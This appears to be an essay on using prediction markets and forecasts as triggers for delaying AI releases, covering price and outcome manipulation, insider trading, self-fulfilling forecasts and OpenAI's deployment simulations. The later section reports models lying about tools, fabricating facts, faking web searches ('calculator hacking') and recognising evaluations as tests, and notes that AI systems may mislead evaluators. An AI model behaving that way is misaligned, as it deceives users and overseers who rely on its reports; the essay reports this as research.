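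This works only if outsiders can find out the truth, as they can for an election or a football match. But the people who know most about an unreleased AI model work for its developer, and if the rules bar them from trading, there may be no traders left who can tell that a price of 10 cents is too low.

The argument also assumes that whoever uses the price keeps trusting it. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2022), in *Manipulation and (Mis)trust in Prediction Markets*, found that managers in an experiment relied too little on prices when there were manipulators in the market. Suspecting manipulation led them to worse decisions even when there was none. Theory suggests that openness helps, since in *Market Manipulation with Outside Incentives*, by Chen, Gao and colleagues, the damage done by a trader with an outside stake depends on whether the other traders know about the stake.

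### Bets on 817 live markets

The best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from Rasooly and Rozzi (2025), in *How manipulable are prediction markets?*. They worked on Manifold, where people trade in the platform's own currency, which at the time could be turned into donations to charity. They randomly assigned 817 markets, many of them on politics, war or AI, to three groups. They traded to raise the price by five percentage points in one group and to lower it by five in another, and left the third alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than about two dollars to move.

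Just after the bets, the raised and lowered groups were 10 points further apart than they would otherwise have been. The gap was still 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60.

Earlier researchers had mostly found that such effects vanish. In a racetrack experiment by the economist Colin Camerer, they disappeared within about 20 minutes, but he cancelled his bets before the race, and regular bettors probably had a good idea of what the odds should be. Studies of past attempts to manipulate election markets could not establish what the price would have been without them. Rasooly and Rozzi could compare hundreds of markets that differed only by random assignment.

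They offer two reasons why other traders don't fully undo the change. First, traders who think a price is five points too high bet against it, but cautious ones stake only part of their money. In their basic simulation, prices recovered by only about 40% for this reason. Second, traders may take the new price as a sign that someone knows something they don't. If traders believe the price completely, it never recovers. Five points may have been a good size for the change because it was large enough to matter but small enough to look plausible.

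When the same question also appeared on Metaculus, a separate forecasting site, 47% of the effect disappeared within a week, compared with 23% for other questions. The difference is only weakly significant, but it is consistent with traders relying less on the price when they have another estimate. Markets with more traders also recovered faster, by 33% against 17% in those with fewer.

Rasooly and Rozzi later repeated the experiment in 110 markets that used a currency redeemable for dollars, this time moving prices by four points. They spent an average of $15.72 per market. Prices seemed to recover faster than in the earlier experiment, but the group they had pushed up stayed above the group they had pushed down on every day they measured.

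A price distortion that lasts a week can be enough to affect a trigger. If someone pushes a price from 11 cents to 6 and it recovers a quarter of the drop in that week, it is still only about 7 cents, well below the regulator's threshold. It isn't clear how far this extends to large markets. Rasooly and Rozzi's model implies that an expensive push could last longer in a large market because it would cost more to undo, but nobody has tested this.

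A regulator who chooses the most prominent market will not necessarily get the most reliable price. *Price as Focal Point* (Nechepurenko, 2026) cites a comparison by Clinton and Huang of platforms during the 2024 US election campaign, in which the most visible platform, with the deepest trading pools, was the least accurate. The comparison covers one election cycle, and the ranking might change in another.

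The same election shows how a price at a single moment can mislead. After the televised debate in June 2024, the price of a Trump victory on Polymarket jumped by 11 cents, but four hours later it was only 2 cents above where it had started. After the attempt on Trump's life in July, it jumped by almost the same amount and stayed there. Nechepurenko proposes an index that gives more weight to price moves that last, involve many traders, and come from mostly one-sided trading. Giving weight to one-sided trading is a poor choice for a safety trigger, because a determined buyer could raise the index along with the price. Nechepurenko himself notes that such trading can be a sign of manipulation in a thin market.

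### Changing the event instead of the price

A trader can also bet first and then help the bet to come true. This is outcome manipulation, and Ottaviani and Sørensen (2007), in *Outcome Manipulation in Corporate Prediction Markets*, analyse it for a firm whose employees bet on whether a project will finish on time. Each employee can make success more or less likely, at some cost to themselves. If employee $i$ starts with the belief $q_i$ and ends with $\pi_i$,

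$$\log\frac{\pi_i}{1-\pi_i}=\log\frac{q_i}{1-q_i}+\text{evidence}+\sum_j m_j,$$

where $m_j$ is what employee $j$ does to the project, positive if it helps and negative if it hurts. Those who have bet on success help, and those who have bet on failure hinder. Much of this effort cancels out and is simply wasted.

The remaining effects do not cancel out. In the model, two equally cautious traders with different beliefs always make an unlikely event more likely on balance, which is unwelcome in a market on disasters. Each trader's effort grows with the gap between their belief and the price. If the two traders put the chance of an incident at 20% and 5% once everything is counted, the price settles at about 10.3%. The trader betting on the incident is 9.7 points from the price and the other is only 5.3 points away, so the first has nearly twice the incentive to influence the outcome. The result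 assumes that helping to cause an incident costs the same as hindering it. For AI, that assumption could fail in either direction, because developers spend heavily on prevention but a single successful misuse is enough for the contract to pay out.

A sponsor can pay forecasters so that they never profit from harm. Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009), in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*, work out which proper scoring rules have this property. Suppose a forecaster earns one dollar minus their squared error. Someone who has reported a 90% chance of harm gets $0.99 if it happens and $0.19 if it doesn't, so they gain from the harm. If the sponsor adds a dollar whenever there is no harm, they get $1.19 in that case and gain from preventing it. The extra dollar doesn't depend on the report, so honest reporting still maximizes their expected payment.

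The protection is expensive because every forecaster who could cause harm needs the bonus. Shi and colleagues show that in the worst case the cost grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. When a forecast can trigger a delay, a forecaster who earns a dollar for the absence of harm also has a reason to cause that delay. For the model whose risk was 5% with release and 0.5% with delay, the bonus would roughly double what the forecaster gains from a false alarm.

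#### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

The best-documented recent case involves Bitcoin rather than AI. In February 2026 Polymarket launched contracts that settle on the price of Bitcoin every five minutes. Anyone holding one can buy or sell Bitcoin itself just before the deadline. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) reports that after the launch, Bitcoin trading surged at settlement times and the price then swung back. According to the paper's figures as reported by the crypto news site Unchained, net orders on the exchange Binance in the last ten seconds before each close were about 50% above their earlier level, and prices typically reverted within ten seconds.

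About 821 of the roughly 243,000 people who traded the contract profited from the pattern. They made $8.2 million in the affected periods and broke even in the rest. SMU, one author's university, says only $1.28 million moved from ordinary to more sophisticated traders. Both amounts are tiny compared with the Bitcoin market.

Bitcoin's market is too large for most people to move the price for a day, but the traders needed to move it for only a few seconds. The effect was much weaker in Polymarket's 15-minute contracts, and the paper mainly recommends a longer settlement window. Contracts on AI are similarly vulnerable when they depend on a reading at a single moment, such as which model leads a benchmark at midnight on the last day of the month.

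### Insiders and release dates

Trading patterns suggest that people have already made money from private knowledge of AI releases. In December 2025 a handful of Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new language model by the 13th. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on the 11th, and four of the accounts together made over $13,000, according to The Information's *Polymarket Bets on OpenAI, Google Raise Insider Trading Suspicions* (2025). Earlier, 13 new accounts had bet more than $309,000 before OpenAI launched its browser, according to VCPost's *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), citing a Wired investigation.

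The data firm Unusual Whales has flagged 77 suspicious positions in 60 accounts, going back to March 2023, around events such as the releases of Sora and GPT-5. According to Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*, the firm looked at factors including account age, trading history and bet size. A lucky trader with a new account and no inside information could fit the same description, so the flags don't prove insider trading.

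In one case, OpenAI confirmed that it had fired an employee who had used confidential information to trade on prediction markets, but it did not disclose the employee's name or the trades. The company's policy forbids staff to use such information for personal gain, and a spokesperson said this includes trading on prediction markets. The Information found that other companies were making sure their stock-trading rules also cover these bets.

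The platforms have been less consistent. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* points out that Polymarket and Kalshi had courted people with inside information, saying they provide a "signal". Yet Kalshi also polices its users. Pollard (2026), in *MrBeast fired video editor after the predictions market Kalshi accused the employee*, reports that Kalshi accused a video editor for the YouTube star MrBeast of insider trading after about 4,000 dollars of trades with "near-perfect" success, and that the editor's employer fired the editor. The same month, a researcher announced that he would name a company whose staff traded on secrets, and Polymarket opened a market on which company it would be. Bloomberg's *Polymarket Insider-Trading Bet May Have Attracted More Insiders* (2026) describes well-timed trades on that market too.

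#### Does insider trading make the forecast better?

There is a serious case for letting insiders trade. If a contract on a release by 30 June costs 70 cents and an engineer knows that the release is ready for the 25th, the engineer buys, the price rises to 90 cents, and everyone else gets a better forecast. Ordinary traders lose money to the engineer, but someone who only wants the information has no reason to object. Chakraborty and Das (2014), in *On Manipulation in Prediction Markets When Participants Influence Outcomes Directly*, note that the people who can influence an outcome may also be the source of a market's information about it.

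Suppose the trader is a manager who can postpone the release. When a contract on a June release trades at 90 cents, a bet against it costs 10 cents. The manager spends 5,000 dollars on 50,000 of these bets, finds a pretext for another week of checks that pushes the release past June, and collects 50,000 dollars. The 90% forecast was accurate until the manager saw how much they could earn by delaying the release. Such a trade pays more when the market is more confident of a June release, because betting against it costs less.

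In hindsight, insider trading may seem to have made the market more accurate, because the manager's purchases pushed the price towards what then happened. But the manager made the price accurate by changing the release date. The argument that insider trading improves accuracy holds only for people who know the date and have no say in it. An outsider looking at an anonymous account can't tell whether the trader helped set the date.

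Triggers can depend on release dates as well as risks. Anthropic's promise to delay a model applies only if Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. If it took that evidence from a prediction market on its rivals' releases, a rival's employee could trade to make the competition look closer than it is.

Insiders are also less useful where a safety trigger needs them most. If an employee who had seen a failed safety test traded on it, a delay would void the trades, so insiders can profit more easily from information about launch plans than from information about danger.

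### What would reduce the conflict

Position limits cap what one account can stake. In the earlier example, the developer's sales would tie up about 437,500 dollars, because a seller must set aside enough to pay out if the harm occurs. With a limit of 5,000 dollars, the developer would need 88 accounts, while the campaigner would need only eight. People who can open 13 new accounts before a browser launch could probably open eight, so limits do little unless the platform checks identities. Limits also restrict the informed traders who would push the price back. Position limits seem the weakest of the remedies, particularly in markets that are already too thin.

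Excluding people with a stake is better targeted. An employer can see who had access to a secret and can fire them, but a trading platform can do neither. A sensible rule would bar anyone who can change the release or the test, along with the developer, its rivals and anyone acting for them. The market would then lose its best-informed traders. A regulator can recover some of what they know by giving independent evaluators access to the developer's records, as Abaluck proposes, or by asking the company to run an internal market. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2010) found in *Corporate prediction markets* that markets at Google, Ford and a third firm were relatively efficient, even though some traders may have had ulterior motives. Those markets had weak incentives, however, and they probably would not have worked as well if a delay costing 10 million dollars had depended on their prices.

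A regulator can guard against outcome manipulation by using contracts on outcomes too large for any trader to move, which is one of the tests that Fradkin and colleagues set. Traders can still manipulate the price of these contracts, however, and few of them concern a particular model. If the regulator has to use a smaller outcome, it can average over several benchmarks, or over weeks instead of one day. Averaging the price over time, as MetaDAO does, helps against price manipulation, though Rasooly and Rozzi's results suggest that in a market with little trading the averaging would have to last for months.

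Using several independent forecasting groups would help against both shading and price manipulation. If the regulator took the median of a market, an expert panel and a set of evaluators, someone who corrupted one of the three could move the result only as far as the next estimate. The faster recovery of Manifold markets with a counterpart on Metaculus suggests that a second forecast also protects the market itself. But the groups must actually be independent. A panel that starts from the market price will pass on any manipulation of that price, and three groups that rely on the same selective test results from a developer will all make the same mistake.

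Withholding information is therefore the behaviour that most needs its own remedy, and the only one available is a penalty for concealment. A developer that saves 10 million dollars by hiding a bad result, with a 20% chance of discovery, would not be deterred by a fine below 50 million. Raising the chance of discovery to 80% would lower that threshold to 12.5 million, so audits and whistleblower protection may achieve more than a larger fine. Even a developer that discloses everything can report only what its tests found, and an AI system may mislead its evaluators.

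## How to judge a forecast after the trigger has fired

Even if a developer discloses everything and its forecasters are honest, a long record of decisions may not show whether their warnings were right. Suppose the forecasters assessed 100 models and put the risk of harm from release at 5% for 60 of them and 30% for the other 40. The developer's threshold was 10%, so it released the 60 and delayed the 40 to add safeguards. Three of the released models and one of the delayed models led to harm.

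| | 60 released models | 40 delayed models |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast risk if released | 5% | 30% |
| Harms on record | 3 | 1 |
| Harms if the developer had released all 100 and the warnings were right | 3 | 12 |
| Harms if the developer had released all 100 and the warnings were false alarms | 3 | 1 |

The developer sees the same four harms whether the warnings were right and the delays prevented 11 others, or the warnings were false alarms and the delays prevented none.

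Three harms in 60 releases is exactly 5%, so the forecasters look perfectly calibrated when only the released models are checked. They would look the same even if all 40 warnings were wrong, because no model with a 30% forecast was released. A developer therefore can't use this record to show that its forecasters can spot dangerous models.

Forecasters can make a worse mistake if they recalibrate using all 100 cases. Their forecasts averaged 15% and harm followed in 4% of cases, so they seem to have overestimated the risk almost fourfold. If they scale down every forecast to match, 30% becomes 8%, which is below the threshold. The developer then releases the next 40 models that would previously have been forecast at 30%, and about 12 of them cause harm if the original forecasts were right. The forecasters will raise their numbers again only after that harm has occurred.

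Statistical models can drift in the same way. *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) constructs a case in which a better model appears worse. The original model sorts people into only two risk groups, while its replacement has the same mathematical form as the true risk. But the replacement is trained on outcomes that people have already changed by acting on the original scores. *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission* describes this problem in practice, with a Scottish score for emergency hospital admissions. General practitioners could already see version 3, and might act on it, while the team prepared version 4.

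*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* suggests giving less statistical weight to outcomes that earlier decisions have influenced, though this leaves less data to learn from. The loss would be severe for a trigger, because leaving out the influenced outcomes would remove all 40 delayed models, and so every case in which the forecast gave a warning.

### Predictions that confirm themselves

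Acting on a forecast can also make a bad decision look right. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of its side effects. The hospital builds a model to predict who will survive six months, and treats only patients with good prospects. The model correctly predicts that patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner. But these tumours also respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from the patients it helps and keeps giving it to those it doesn't.

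Some invented numbers show why the hospital might not notice. Suppose 70% of patients with slow-growing tumours survive six months with or without radiotherapy. For fast-growing tumours, 50% survive with it and 30% without it. Once the hospital follows the model and withholds radiotherapy from patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more in every 100 of them die within six months. But the model gets better at telling survivors from the rest. This is usually measured by the AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random survivor above a random patient who died, with ties counting as half. If the two kinds of tumour are equally common, the AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.70.

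A calibration check would do better, because it would show that the model predicted 50% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours when only 30% survived. But if the hospital then retrains the model on the new data, its forecast for these patients drops to 30% and treating them looks even more futile.

In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found that harmful models could keep or improve their AUC even when no treatment effects were extreme. They also proved that a model calibrated both on past data and after people start using it has made no useful difference, because either nobody's treatment has changed or it has changed only where treatment has no effect. The proof covers a simple setting in which doctors previously treated everyone or no one and the model uses one yes-or-no feature.

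The same reasoning applies to a trigger. Suppose forecasters learned the risks while the developer was releasing every model, and the developer then starts delaying those they rate as dangerous. Delays that work should make the forecasts less accurate, so if the forecasts still match the outcomes, the delays are achieving nothing. If the warnings about the 100 models in the table were right, the forecasts would have had an AUC of 0.74 had the developer released every model. With the delays, the AUC is 0.42, which is worse than guessing. Van Amsterdam and colleagues list a drop like this as a sign of benefit when the outcome is undesirable and nobody received the treatment before. But if the warnings were false alarms, the AUC would be 0.42 with or without the delays. To find out whether the warnings were right, the developer needs results from a period when nobody acted on them, and it would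 be reckless to create such a period for a catastrophic risk.

A trigger can also stop a developer from noticing that conditions have changed. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes a rule that denies patients a machine that oxygenates their blood outside the body if their predicted chance of survival is below 10%. If the machines improve, the excluded patients might benefit, but there will be no data on this because none of them gets the treatment. Likewise, a developer that always holds back a certain kind of model may not learn that its safeguards have become good enough to release one.

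Random assignment can expose a self-fulfilling prediction. King and Mertens recount a school experiment from the 1960s in which researchers picked about a fifth of the pupils at random and told teachers that these children would soon show remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, their IQ scores had risen more than the other children's. Because the choice was random, the predictions seem to have caused the difference. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a similar test for medical models, in which only some caregivers, chosen at random, can use the model. A regulator could share forecasts with only some AI developers, but there are so few developers and disasters that the comparison would probably show nothing.

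### Floods and epidemics

Humanitarian agencies avoid much of this problem by tying payments to a hazard that the aid cannot alter. Before the severe floods in Bangladesh in July 2020, the UN's World Food Programme (WFP) used forecasts of upstream water flow to trigger cash payments. The Center for Global Development describes a two-stage trigger in which preparations began 10 days before a predicted one-in-five-year flood and the cash went out five days before the peak. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *Anticipatory action for monsoon flooding in Bangladesh* dates the start of preparations to 4 July and full activation to 11 July. WFP paid almost 23,000 households within five days of activation.

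Each household received 4,500 taka, enough to buy food for about two weeks. Anticipation Hub's *Generating evidence on the impact of WFP's anticipatory cash transfers* puts this at 53 US dollars, so the payments totaled about 1.2 million dollars before delivery costs. The money arrived 100 days earlier than in WFP's response to the 2019 floods.

*Anticipatory Cash Transfers in Climate Disaster Response* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2021) compares households that received cash with households that missed out because of administrative constraints during the hurried roll-out. Pople and colleagues found that recipients were 36% less likely to go a whole day without food during the flood. Three months later, recipients were eating better, had lost fewer assets and had borrowed on less costly terms. The comparison group was not random, so some of the difference may reflect which households the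 constraints affected. In 2024 WFP randomly chose villages to receive 5,000 taka either two days before a flood or after it, which separates the benefit of receiving cash early from the benefit of receiving it at all.

The agencies could judge the forecast and the aid separately. They could tell from the river whether the flood had come, regardless of who had received money, and from household surveys whether the money had helped. An AI developer that delays a model must judge both the warning and the delay from a single outcome.

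The Bangladesh Red Crescent used an explicit probability in the same season. Anticipation Hub's *Does cash assistance make a difference before floods* reports that the Red Crescent's trigger required at least a 50% chance of a flood of a size expected once in ten years. The forecast came on 24 June, and the Red Crescent paid 3,789 households in the first four days of July, more than two weeks before the peak. Over enough years, anyone can check whether such floods follow at least half of these forecasts. A false alarm also wastes relatively little, since the money still buys food for poor families.

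Epidemics are more like AI releases, because when officials respond to a forecast with restrictions, they change the number of infections. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (Góis, Mofakhami et al., 2025) warns that pandemic forecasts that might have been accurate can erode public trust when people's reactions stop the forecasts from coming true. In the paper's model, people use Bayes' rule to decide how far to trust a forecaster, based on past accuracy.

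This rule can go badly wrong for release decisions. Suppose a regulator is evenly divided between an outside forecaster, who puts the risk at 40% for each of five models, and its own staff, who put it at 5%. It delays all five and no harm follows. If it scores both sides on this outcome, its trust in the forecaster becomes

$$\frac{0.5\times0.60^5}{0.5\times0.60^5+0.5\times0.95^5}\approx9\%.$$

The regulator has scored forecasts about release against what happened after a delay. If both sides agreed that a delay would bring the risk down to 5%, they gave the same probability to what happened, so the regulator's trust should stay at 50%.

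Rewarding accuracy can also make the outcome worse. In a model by Góis and colleagues, people choose whether to help prevent a disaster, and they succeed only if enough of them help. If each person hears that nobody else will help, helping seems pointless, so a forecast of no cooperation comes true. The researchers prove that a forecaster who keeps retraining for accuracy is likely to end up with too few people helping. Using the forecasts to encourage cooperation led to better results but made the forecasts less accurate.

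Epidemic forecasters can reduce the problem by forecasting only a short way ahead. Boeken and colleagues cite Covid-19 forecasts by Bracher and colleagues that covered periods so short that new restrictions should hardly affect the numbers. Short-range forecasts are good for checking a forecaster's skill, but a safety trigger has to give warning early enough for someone to change the outcome.

### AI forecasts checked after release

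OpenAI has predicted how often a model would misbehave and then checked the predictions against real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took past ChatGPT conversations, removed the old model's last reply and had a new model write a replacement. An AI grader measured how often each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour appeared in the new replies, and these rates were the forecasts. After GPT-5.4 was released, the team ran the same grader on about 700,000 real conversations.

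The simulations were good at predicting whether a problem would grow or shrink. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulations got the direction right in 12 of them, compared with seven for OpenAI's standard tests on difficult prompts. The simulations were less reliable on the size of the change, as some of the results for GPT-5.4 show (all rates are per 100,000 replies).

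| Misbehaviour | Previous model | Forecast | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Fabricated facts | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Calculator hacking | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The forecast for lying about tools was impressive, since the rate had tripled. But calculator hacking, in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search, was 21 times as common as predicted. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, which OpenAI can probably reduce. On average across the 20 categories, the forecasts were no better than assuming no change from the previous model (p = 0.66).

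Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts before the release in March 2026. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts in April, a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. The new forecasts at first seemed to do somewhat better against the no-change assumption (p = 0.20), but the team later found that it had mistyped one of the previous model's rates, which favoured the simulation. Readers can follow all this because the team kept each version and its date.

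The published record of forecasts may become less informative as OpenAI relies on the forecasts more. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the company has already used insights from these simulations to inform deployment decisions. The team can check a forecast only if the model is released. If an alarming forecast leads OpenAI to retrain a model or hold it back, nobody will see how that version would have behaved, and the record will increasingly consist of forecasts that reassured the company.

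Simulations also miss rare events. OpenAI puts the limit of its method at about one in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of a million.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to get around this limit by extrapolating. A prompt that seems harmless may still produce a dangerous answer once in a million attempts. The researchers estimate this probability for every prompt in a small test and look at how it grows for the most dangerous prompts as the test gets larger. Suppose it is $10^{-6}$ for the worst prompt in 100 and $10^{-4}$ for the worst in 1,000. In their method, the logarithm of the probability shrinks in magnitude by the same factor, here two-thirds, each time the number of prompts grows tenfold. The worst prompt in 100,000 would therefore have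 about a 1.7% chance of producing a dangerous answer.

Jones and colleagues used 900 prompts to forecast the risk at 90,000, and 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true figure. This is useful to a developer that wants to know whether a safeguard will fail at scale. However, they checked the forecasts on simulated prompts drawn from the same source as the test, whereas real attackers change their methods.

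### Better records for rare catastrophes

The nearest equivalent of a river level is the model's score on a test held before the release decision, because anyone can check a forecast of that score whatever the developer decides. The simulated conversations may give more trustworthy scores than ordinary tests because the model is less likely to recognise them as tests. When OpenAI asked GPT-5.2 to classify conversations, it labelled as tests 5.1% of the simulated ones, 5.4% of the real ones and almost all of the traditional evaluations.

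Besides a correct forecast of the score, the developer needs to know how much danger a given score indicates. People have seen many floods and know roughly what a given flow does to a village. Nobody has comparable data on how often models with a given score contribute to a biological attack, so the developer cannot tell from the score whether the threshold is in the right place.

A developer can also archive a forecast for each option, with the date, the planned safeguards and the forecasters' reasons. If the archived forecasts give a 30% chance of harm for release and 2.5% for delay, a harmless delay doesn't show that the 30% was wrong. The forecast for release still goes unchecked unless the developer sometimes releases models at random despite a warning. Góis and colleagues note that people may ignore a message with several scenarios because it is too complicated, though this should matter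 less for a regulator than for the public.

For catastrophes, even the outcome of the option the developer chooses is very little evidence of whether the forecast was accurate. If forecasters put the risk at 1% per release, about 300 releases would have to pass without a catastrophe before the record was strong evidence that their forecast was too high. The chance of no catastrophe in 20 releases is 82% if the true risk is 1% per release and 98% if it is 0.1%. A clean record over 20 releases therefore does little to distinguish the two risks, even though the tenfold difference could determine whether a release is acceptable.

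Staged releases produce evidence sooner, and they limit the damage from common problems such as fraud. They are much worse at revealing rare ones. If each user has a one-in-ten-million chance of causing a disaster with the model, a trial with 1,000 users has a 0.01% chance of revealing the danger. A release to 100 million users would lead to ten disasters on average.

The early stages may also have stricter safeguards than the later ones. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 describes starting conservatively and adjusting based on real-world use. The new cybersecurity safeguards blocked roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. If no serious attack occurs during such a period, the safeguards may have worked, or the model may never have been very dangerous. The developer has to decide whether to loosen the safeguards without knowing which is true. OpenAI's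 *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that the absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Forecasts of smaller events, such as the frequency of attempted fraud next month, are the most practical way to build a track record. Abaluck's proposed tests for AI evaluators rely on such events. Developers will respond to warnings about fraud too, but they can more safely ignore some of them to see what happens. A few hundred such forecasts would show whether a forecaster can tell a 5% risk from a 30% risk.

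Skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to catastrophes. OpenAI's simulations had a typical error of 1.5-fold but missed the rise in calculator hacking. A disaster may also depend on something that rarely affects monthly fraud figures, such as whether a terrorist group takes an interest in the model. And a forecaster can score well on ordinary events without being able to tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance.
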